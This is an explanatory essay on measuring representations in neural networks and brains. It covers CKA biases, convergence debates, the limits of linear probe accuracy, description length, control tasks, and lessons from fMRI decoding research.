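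CKA can also be high when two representations have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers and found that ordinary CKA approached its maximum of 1 as the number of columns grew larger than the number of rows. By a formula they cite, two random tables with P columns and N rows each would score about P / (P + N + 1). Two unrelated sets of activations, each with 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 texts, would therefore score about 0.80 if they varied equally in every direction. The inflation is smaller when a few directions account for most of the variation, as they often do in real networks.

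The same happened with recordings of human brain activity. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures people had seen, the ordinary CKA score between the recordings and image networks barely changed. A corrected version, debiased CKA, gave roughly zero for both random and shuffled data, and a small positive score for correctly matched recordings.

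Debiased CKA is too low when researchers record only some of the units, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. According to their formula, two identical populations with 300 effective dimensions would score about 0.4 instead of 1 if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. They propose an estimator that corrects for limited samples of both inputs and units. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network.

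### Whether networks are converging

These biases matter for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that network size alone can raise the scores. Wider networks have more units per input, which inflates CKA as in the random tables. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so depth gives more chances for a high score. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two networks many times and found the best pair of layers after each shuffle. They then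 rescaled the index so that any score at or below a high percentile of these chance results became 0.

After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. Agreement still increased with model size on indices such as mutual nearest neighbors, which counts how many of an input's closest neighbors are the same in both networks. The distances to those neighbors didn't show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

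In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbor index is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. They therefore built a global index that ignores exact distances. For each network, they linked all the inputs into one connected tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links the two trees share. This index also rose with model capacity after correction. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of shared links to agree, and the same happened when they added a distance requirement to the neighbor index.

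This is persuasive on the main point, since the new index is global and still shows convergence. The strictest version of the distance requirement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it gives almost no credit to a pair of distances that differ by 1%, and few measurements of separately trained networks could agree that closely. The intermediate setting, which gives that pair about 37% credit, is better evidence that distances converge less than relations do.

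The neighbor index can detect faint concepts that CKA misses. In the example with CKA of 0.9999, if language takes only two values while the second concept varies continuously, an input's nearest neighbors are all in its own language, and the second concept alone determines which inputs they are. With 1,000 inputs, half in each language, and ten neighbors for each input, the two networks would share only about 2% of neighbors. In a real network, hundreds of other concepts also affect the distances, so a single faint one would usually have much less influence. Convergence in neighbors is therefore not evidence that networks have converged on any particular concept.

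### Networks that look alike and compute different things

Even with plenty of inputs and no outliers, a similarity index can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks trained on an easy task, a hard task or both. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Hermann and Lampinen had reported the same result in 2020. The networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

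In another comparison, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to compute different pairs of concepts, five networks for each pair. Some networks that computed the same two hard concepts looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy concepts. The result was much the same when they used angles instead of ordinary distances, so it does not depend only on the overall size of the activations. One likely reason is that networks can compute the same hard concept through different intermediate results.

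This undermines a common way of judging models of the brain. Researchers often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the highest similarity a model could reach, and any remaining difference as noise. The easy-task networks in this experiment matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched each other, so they would count as excellent models by that standard, even though their activations don't solve the hard tasks.

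Model stitching tests function more directly, by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that one variant of CKA could differ considerably from the similarity indicated by stitching. It also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas stitching measures performance on a task.

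### A defence in terms of readouts

The best defence of CKA comes from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start with a target that assigns a number to each input, such as +1 for a sarcastic review and −1 for a sincere one. For each of the two networks, they find the linear readout that best matches the target, with a penalty for large weights. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products. The total is high if the target can be read off both networks in the same way. Averaging this total over random targets and scaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly linear CKA.

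So CKA measures something about the information one can read from two networks. But the targets in the average assign an unrelated random value to each input, and hardly any of them correspond to a concept that anyone would name. Reading a faint concept at full strength also takes large weights, which CKA penalizes, so the concept's readout stays faint. Harvey and colleagues show that CCA follows from penalizing the size of the readout's output instead, and this penalty doesn't put faint concepts at a disadvantage.

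The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on how hard we assume it is for later layers to amplify a faint signal. In the network with an easy and a hard concept, the final layer amplified the hard one well enough to answer perfectly. CKA's penalty poorly reflects what that layer could do, although it may suit networks where noise or limited training makes amplification difficult.

### Asking CKA about one concept

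Harvey and colleagues' framework could also be used to compare two networks on a single concept, by fixing the target instead of averaging over random ones. In the example with a CKA of 0.9999, taking sarcasm as the target gives a similarity of exactly 0, because sarcasm cannot be read out from the second network. Harvey and colleagues mention fixed targets as promising for testing specific hypotheses, but do not try them on trained networks. A researcher who did would also need to report how well each readout matches the target, since a similarity near 0 can mean that one network lacks the concept or that both do.

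One could also compute CKA between a single network's activations and a concept's labels. For a yes-or-no concept, a formula in Kornblith and colleagues' paper implies that

CKA(activations, label) = R² × √D

where R² is the variance explained, calculated on the same inputs, and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ². Within one layer, D is the same for every concept, so CKA ranks the concepts exactly as variance explained does. It also inherits the same blind spot: the perfectly readable concept that occupied one of 1,000 numbers would have a CKA of about 0.03.

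The formula also complicates comparisons between layers. A concept that explains 5% of the variance would score 0.1 in a layer with four effective dimensions and 0.5 in a layer with 100. Someone tracking the score through a network might think the concept was becoming more prominent when the only change was that the rest of the activity had spread across more dimensions.

A more practical approach is to choose inputs on which the dominant concepts don't vary. Comparing the two example networks on texts in a single language would remove variation in the concept they share and lower CKA from 0.9999 to 0. On real texts, other concepts would still vary, so a high score would again show agreement only on the strongest of them. The result may also not hold for other inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarities between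 models hold across datasets depends mainly on training objectives, less on architecture or size.

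## Linear probe accuracy: how easily a concept can be read off

Unlike CKA, a linear probe can amplify faintly represented concepts. Its accuracy is therefore a good measure of whether a linear readout can recover a concept, but a worse measure of prominence, because many concepts reach the maximum accuracy.

### From labelled examples to a score

To probe for sarcasm, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the model and saves one activation for each. Some of the reviews form a training set and the rest a test set. For an activation x, the probe computes the score

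s = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. Accuracy is the share of test reviews that get a score with the right sign.

Accuracy on the training set is poor evidence that a concept is easy to read off. If an activation contains more numbers than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image network, using 100 images for each. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

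Accuracy also depends on how common the concept is. If one review in a hundred is sarcastic, a probe that labels every review "sincere" is 99% accurate. AUROC, the chance that a random sarcastic review scores higher than a random sincere one, would be 0.5 for this probe if it gives every review the same score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it.

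Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a probe's score for a single text differs from its accuracy. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) mixed different numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance topics into ten-sentence paragraphs. For the best kind of probe, the correlation between the score and the number of such sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93. The score can therefore track how much of a concept a text contains, but this doesn't show how prominently the model represents the concept.

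### Why two concepts at 99% can differ

Suppose the scores for each label follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two averages lie Δ apart. With equal numbers of each label and the threshold halfway between the averages, accuracy is Φ(Δ/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. A separation Δ/σ of 4 gives an accuracy of 97.7%, 6 gives 99.87%, and 10 gives 99.99997%. On a test set of 200 reviews, separations of 6 and 10 would usually both give 100% accuracy.

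Even when known exactly, a probe's accuracy doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of Δ to σ. One concept might move the activation by 10 units along a direction where the spread is 2, and another by 1 unit where the spread is 0.2. A probe would be 99.4% accurate for both, although the first concept contributes 100 times as much variance.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, scrambled two numbers with a fixed random function and trained small networks to make the numbers recoverable by a linear readout. The readout was perfect (R² = 1.000) whether or not training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But the two numbers explained 99% of the variance in the activations with the penalty and only 78% without it. The researchers hypothesize that reading a number from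 a low-variance direction requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the number into high-variance directions.

The readout was also almost perfect in wide, untrained networks, although the numbers explained only about 20% of the variance. A mathematical result about random features explains this. If a layer has enough random nonlinear units, some weighted sum of them closely approximates almost any smooth function of the input. A probe can therefore score highly because the layer is wide, even if the network has learned nothing about the concept.

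### Counting examples, margins and dimensions

One way around the ceiling is to count how many labelled examples a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. In the earlier example, an activation has 1,000 numbers, one of which is +1 or −1 depending on the concept while the others vary at random. The simplest probe uses the mean difference as its direction. After training on ten examples of each kind, it would classify only about 55% of new cases correctly, because chance differences in the 999 irrelevant numbers outweigh the relevant one. It would need about 2,700 examples of each kind to reach 99%.

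If the relevant number were +20 or −20 instead, one example of each kind would be enough to train a probe to almost perfect accuracy. A linear probe can read both versions without error, but the concept explains 0.1% of the variance in the first and 29% in the second. Counting the examples a probe needs therefore recovers some of the information about variance that accuracy leaves out.

The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. In the ±1 version, least-squares regression could find the relevant number exactly from about 1,000 examples in total. The mix of examples matters too. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With ten or fewer positive examples, adding hundreds of extra negative ones raised the best probes' AUROC by about 0.05 on average, but the gain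 nearly vanished with 50 to 150 positives. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, but the researchers probed only one layer per model, so the choice of layer may have affected this trend.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared concepts using 10 to 590 artificial conversations for each. If its title is right, the number of examples a probe needs depends heavily on whether the training conversations resemble the test conversations. An auditor would then have to match training data quality across concepts before treating that number as a fact about the model.

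The separation Δ/σ, often called a margin, is a graded measure. Researchers need to measure Δ on test examples and divide it by the spread σ, because raw scores have no fixed scale. When a probe separates its training data perfectly, unpenalized logistic regression keeps increasing the weights without limit. Scales also differ between models. The average score on Palit and colleagues' toxicity prompts was 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, but this doesn't mean that Gemma represents toxicity 240 times as strongly.

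Another measure is the number of dimensions a probe needs. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compresses activations with PCA and measures probe accuracy at each number of dimensions. However, PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so a concept in a low-variance direction, such as the hard concept that Lampinen and colleagues studied, seems to need more dimensions than it does.

### Description length

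*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's final quality and the effort needed to reach it in one number. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to learn all the labels. If both have the same trained probe, and it assigns probability p to the correct label, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

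In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels and costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. If the probe learns from few examples, the later blocks take few bits to encode.

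Suppose two yes-or-no concepts each have 10,000 examples, half of them positive, and both probes end up 99% accurate. If their probabilities are well calibrated, each label then takes about 0.08 bits to encode on average, compared with 1 bit at chance. If one probe performs at chance for the first 100 examples and the other for the first 3,000, their description lengths are about 900 and 3,600 bits, a fourfold difference despite equal final accuracy.

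A "variational" version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[log₂ p(labels)]

Alice and Bob agree on a probability distribution over the probe's weights, α, before training, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, and it gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels, given weights drawn from β. Weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions take fewer bits to send.

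Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". In one run, the probe was 97.48% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. With a different random seed for the probe, the second layer came out ahead, at 97.48% to the first layer's 97.38%. The description lengths were more stable and further apart, at about 96,000 bits for the first layer and 115,000 for the second in the online version.

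They also compared the trained model with a copy in which all the weights above the word embeddings were random. On a second dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the copy, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, respectively.

Description length still depends on the size of the dataset. With a million examples instead of 10,000, the two concepts above would need about 80,900 and 83,600 bits, which are almost the same. Description length also varies with the number of possible labels and how common each one is, so a fair comparison of concepts needs equal numbers of examples and similar label distributions.

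### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the check for memorisation that uses randomly assigned labels. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

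On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate for real parts of speech and 71.2% for random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. This result supports the common preference for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

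Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Description length, like accuracy, ranks the first layer higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer, which makes the random tags easier to learn there. Subtracting the control score is fair if the probe also learns the real tags by memorising words, but a high control score shows only that it could have.

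*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The random tags in a control task depend on the word, and activations usually contain information about which word they came from, so the representation also contributes to the control score. Voita and Titov found that probes on ELMo's word embeddings were more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a much greater description length, 302,000 bits against 173,000, because learning them took more data.

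Researchers still use control tasks, but the right control depends on which shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying in an activation from a model's chain of thought will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper's controls therefore include labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

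For a concept that belongs to a whole text, random labels are a weak control. Memorising the labels of the training texts doesn't help a probe label new ones, so its test accuracy stays near chance however much it can memorise. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes-or-no task, while probes trained on the correct labels scored almost 100%. Such a control can reveal leaks between the training and test sets, but subtracting its score lowers every probe's accuracy by about the same amount.

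### Information and ease of access

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A network computes its activations from the input sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so no information is lost. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, both before and after training.

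If "knows" means "contains information about", this makes the question of how much a network "knows" about grammar trivial. Pimentel and colleagues also reject preferring simple probes when the aim is to measure information. For that aim, they argue, the best probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is, and finding information in the activations is the same as learning the task from them.

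The theorem is right, but their experiments show why researchers still care about how easily information can be extracted. They compared the multilingual version of BERT with simple word embeddings that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about parts of speech than these embeddings. But in six of eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT, because the probes couldn't learn to extract all of it from a limited number of examples. So the estimates partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

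Pimentel and colleagues accept that networks may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of this ease. Linear probe accuracy, the number of examples a probe needs and description length are all possible measures, and each rests on assumptions about how the information is extracted. Linear probe accuracy assumes that extraction can only use weighted sums. This is a reasonable approximation of a network's next step, since the next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums, but the later layers together can compute much more than a linear probe.

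### Correlated properties

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Photographs of horses often contain grass, so a "horse" probe may partly detect grass. To test for this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images without horses that the probe had labelled "horse". They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses, then tested it on images of horses. Across all 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, even though they were trained without any examples of the concept. The original probes averaged 81%.

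This result is less conclusive than it seems because the researchers chose images that the first probe had scored highly. Such images differ from the rest partly along the first probe's direction, so the second probe would tend to find that direction again even if the first had learned only the concept itself.

Their test with new backgrounds is stronger evidence. They placed each object in front of a random image that didn't contain the concept and called the score "hard accuracy". The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline scored 63% on ordinary images and 59% on altered ones, so they relied less on the background. But no method exceeded 61% on the altered images. The artificial backgrounds may have disrupted the network's processing as well as removing helpful cues.

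Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose two other metrics. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from within the object's outline. It averaged 16% for standard probes and about 23% for those trained on outlines. Augmentation robustness measures how small a share of the activation's movement is along the probe's direction when the image changes in an irrelevant way, such as being flipped. The scores were all above 0.9, but this isn't very reassuring. In a layer with 10,000 numbers, a random direction would score about 0.99, because almost any change is nearly perpendicular to it.

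Language researchers can measure a version of hard accuracy by training a probe in one context and testing it in another. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures the direction that separates squares from circles, once among red shapes and once among blue ones. Under mild assumptions, the cosine of the angle between these two directions predicts much of the change in error when a probe trained on one color is tested on the other. Similarly, a sarcasm probe that scores 99% on film reviews might fail on political comments if the sarcasm direction differs between the two contexts.

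### Probe accuracy as "concept saliency"

Researchers proposed probe accuracy as a measure of prominence while studying how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually outperformed their weak supervisors. The researchers hoped that the strong models already had a "salient" representation of the task, which the weak labels only had to bring out.

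One suggested measure of a concept's saliency is how well a linear probe can recover it. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on those labels. The strong models' final activations therefore didn't represent most of the tasks in a fully linear way.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the strong models on the weak models' labels, including their mistakes, and trained new probes on correct labels. Those probes averaged 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the last layer, the only one probed. But fine-tuning may have moved information there that was already linearly readable earlier in the network, so the correct answers didn't necessarily become more prominent in the model as a whole.

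The experiment also didn't test whether concepts with higher probe accuracy are easier to bring out with weak labels. That may depend on competition between concepts. A strong model trained on weak labels could learn to give the correct answer or to predict what the weak model would say, and a probe for the correct answer doesn't measure how easily the weak model's answer can be read off. Burns and colleagues listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open question.

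*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The study examined hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Only later checkpoints outperformed their weak supervisors, and success correlated with linear probe accuracy. This fits the saliency idea, but many abilities improve during training, so the correlation doesn't show that linear readability causes success. Comparing different concepts within one checkpoint would be more informative for an auditor.

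Theoretical work has mostly taken the idea as an assumption. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that a strong model stores what it learned in pretraining in linear subspaces, one for each task, and analyses how weak labels could bring out the relevant one. This explains how saliency could help if models are organised this way, but not how to measure it in a real model.

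Palit and colleagues tried to explain why probes work better at some layers than at others. They traced which internal components contribute to a probe's score and found that the shape of this network of contributions predicted probe accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91. At the layers where the toxicity probe was most accurate, a few components contributed most of its score. The test covered only four concepts, and the predictor could train on other layers of the concept it was tested on, so it may not work for a new concept.

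Removing the components that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's choice of next token lowered the average score in Gemma-2-2B from 102.5 to 41.3. The model's top choice didn't change for any of the prompts.

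## What neuroscience learned about decoding

Much of the toxicity probe's score came from components that made no difference to the model's next token. Neuroscientists, who have trained classifiers on brain activity since the early 2000s, faced this problem before anyone probed a language model. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) groups probes with these classifiers as decoding models and reports the main criticism of such models in neuroscience, that the information they decode may have no causal role in what the system does.

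### Reading a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers used to average this signal over a region and check whether it rose during a task. Multivariate pattern analysis, or decoding, keeps each voxel's value. Suppose a volunteer sees stripes that tilt left on some trials and right on others. Researchers train and test a linear classifier on voxels from the primary visual cortex (V1), as they would a probe on a neural network's activations. If the classifier predicts the tilt better than chance, the voxel patterns contain information about it.

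In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) credit decoding with discoveries. For example, Haxby and colleagues showed in 2001 that patterns of brain activity carry information about faces even outside the area that researchers had considered the specialised face module.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues object to what they call the decoder's dictum, the common inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By "represents" they mean that the activity carries the information and plays a role in the brain because it carries that information.

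The dictum is plausible because the brain must read its own signals, and a neuron does this roughly by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can read a property from a region, a neuron that receives the region's output could apparently read it too. Researchers distrust nonlinear decoders because they might extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

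V1 is a good test because its function is well understood. Its neurons respond to the tilt of lines, and neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns. A typical voxel is too large to isolate individual columns, yet linear classifiers decode tilt from V1 well. Ritchie and colleagues list three competing explanations. Voxels may sample the columns unevenly, V1's map of the visual field may have large-scale biases, or the edges of the striped images used as stimuli may produce activity of their own. So even where a region is known to represent the decoded property, a classifier may be using something other than that representation.

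Decoding accuracy can also rank brain regions wrongly. Most neurons in the visual area MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI experiment, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Later work found a direction-related bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbors but not in MT, which appears to explain the difference. This undermines the suggestion that the dictum holds for whichever region gives the best decoding.

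### What defenders of decoding can claim

Ritchie and colleagues list studies and reviews that state or imply the dictum, in answer to the possible defence that nobody believes it. The dictum remains in use. *Canonical template tracking*, a more recent methods paper, states that above-chance decoding reveals the content of brain representations.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, offer a better defence by making a weaker claim, that decoding is a good statistical test for the presence of information. It can exploit noise that several voxels share, and because researchers test the classifier on new data, a poor model of the data usually makes them miss information rather than find some that isn't there. If a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the information, but showing that the brain does so takes further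 evidence. In their words, "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* is more enthusiastic and presents decoding as a principled way to infer mental states from brain activity, but it also describes decoding performance as an overall test that doesn't identify which variables matter.

The strength of decoding as evidence depends on how often decoders succeed on information that a region doesn't use. Suppose a decoder succeeds in 95% of regions that represent a property and in 80% of those that don't. Success then raises the odds that a region represents the property by a factor of only 1.2. If the decoder succeeded in only 5% of regions that don't represent the property, the factor would be 19. Ritchie and colleagues are therefore right that decoding alone is not strong evidence in general, but it can be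 much stronger evidence for some properties than for others.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe how testing a classifier on new images makes a decoding result more informative. A classifier that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one of a dog should work on almost any visual area, and even on the retina, because different images produce different activity there. Adding more photographs doesn't help unless researchers test the classifier on cats and dogs it wasn't trained on. A retinal decoder should then fail, since a simple decoder can't extract an object's identity from the retina. Even success on new animals doesn't show whether the region encodes ear shape, eye shape or some other difference between cats and dogs.

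Another defence appeals to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Williams and colleagues in which volunteers sorted shapes into categories. The category was decodable from the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects, only on trials where the volunteers answered correctly. It was decodable from early visual areas whether or not they answered correctly, which suggests that their answers did not depend directly on the category information there.

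Ritchie and colleagues consider links between decoded information and behaviour valuable but insufficient, because a region's information can correlate with behaviour without being in a format that other regions can use. They want a psychological model to connect the geometry of the activity to behaviour. For instance, Carlson, Ritchie and others found that people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary.

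### A decoder's weights are a filter

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* why a successful decoder's weights can mislead about where the information is. The weights are a filter that has to pick up the signal and cancel whatever else varies in the same measurements. To find where the signal appears, one needs its pattern, which is how much each measurement changes when the signal changes.

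Suppose a researcher records two channels. Channel 1 contains a signal s plus a heartbeat d, and channel 2 contains only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose channel 1 records a signal s plus a heartbeat d, and channel 2 records only d. Let s be +1 or −1 equally often, and let d vary independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. A decoder that uses only channel 1 is right about 63% of the time, because the heartbeat is usually larger than the signal. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers s perfectly. The best decoder therefore gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, so channel 2's weight is as large as channel 1's even though channel 2 contains no signal.

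The pattern can be derived from the weights. Let x be the list of measurements with their averages subtracted, and let ŝ = w · x be the decoder's output. We want the pattern a for which

x = aŝ + ε

where ε is the part of the measurements that is uncorrelated with ŝ. If we multiply both sides by ŝ and average over trials, the term with ε vanishes. The right side becomes a times the variance of ŝ. The left side becomes Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Therefore

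a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, the variance of channel 1 is 1 + 9 = 10. The variance of channel 2 and the covariance between the channels are both 9. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives 10 − 9 = 1 for channel 1 and 9 − 9 = 0 for channel 2. Dividing by Var(ŝ), which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in channel 1 only.

The channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions differed only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gave channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A decoder can also give an informative voxel a weight of zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that this may happen when two voxels carry the same information and the decoder has a penalty that favors few nonzero weights.

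Such penalties don't turn a filter into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues generated 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels each, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor 60%. The weights of an unpenalized decoder correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. Two kinds of penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76, while converting the weights with the formula gave 0.96 to 0.99. The converted patterns also varied much less from one dataset to the next.

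For a decoder fitted by least squares, the formula gives a pattern proportional to the mean difference between the two conditions, m, which researchers could have computed without training a decoder. The decoder's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹m, and multiplying them by Σ cancels the Σ⁻¹. The result holds only approximately for penalised decoders and logistic regression.

Like variance explained, the conversion can't separate properties that occur together. It also depends on how well the decoder extracts the signal.

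### Information that a scan misses

Decoders can also miss information that is present. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in macaque face patches, areas with many neurons that respond to faces. With both methods, they found information about the direction a face was pointing. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, single neurons also strongly represented whose face it was, but the researchers could not decode identity from the scans.

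One plausible reason is that each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. If neurons that respond most to different faces lie next to each other, every face may produce nearly the same total. Neurons that respond most to the same viewpoint may be more clustered, so the total would still differ between viewpoints. A scan-based ranking of face identity and viewpoint would then reflect how the neurons are arranged as well as how strongly they respond.

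A decoder's failure is weak evidence that a brain region lacks some information. The information may be present in a format that a linear classifier can't read, or the researchers may have chosen unsuitable stimuli.

### Information that the animal uses

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose reserving the term "neural code" for features of neural activity that carry stimulus information the animal uses to make its choice.

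Neural activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice even if the animal doesn't use the stimulus information to choose. Suppose an animal must move left after a green light and right after a blue one, and two neurons both fire earlier for green than for blue. The sum of their firing times, measured from when the light came on, then reveals the color. But the rest of the brain may have no signal marking exactly when the light came on, in which case it can use only the difference between the two firing times. If that difference determines the choice but doesn't vary with the color, an experimenter can decode both color and choice from the two neurons, although the color information doesn't help the animal choose.

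Panzeri and colleagues detect such cases by comparing the decoder with the animal on each trial. Their measure, intersection information, is the share of trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly. Suppose the decoder is right on 80% of trials and the animal on 75%. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 60%. If both are right on 72%, the animal tends to succeed when the neurons carry accurate information, as one would expect if it used them. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of the measure based on information theory.

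Comparing average accuracies can fail to show whether an animal uses the information a decoder reads. Suppose the animal's choice also depends on how many times the neurons fire, and only this number gives it useful information about the color. When the colors are hard to tell apart, both the animal and a decoder based on firing times will do worse, so their accuracies will rise and fall together even though the animal doesn't use the color information in the firing times. The reaction-time evidence that Ritchie and colleagues favor seems open to a similar objection. An unclear picture may make activity less distinct in many regions and also slow the response, so the activity's distance from a decoder's boundary could predict reaction time even in a region that the decision doesn't depend on.

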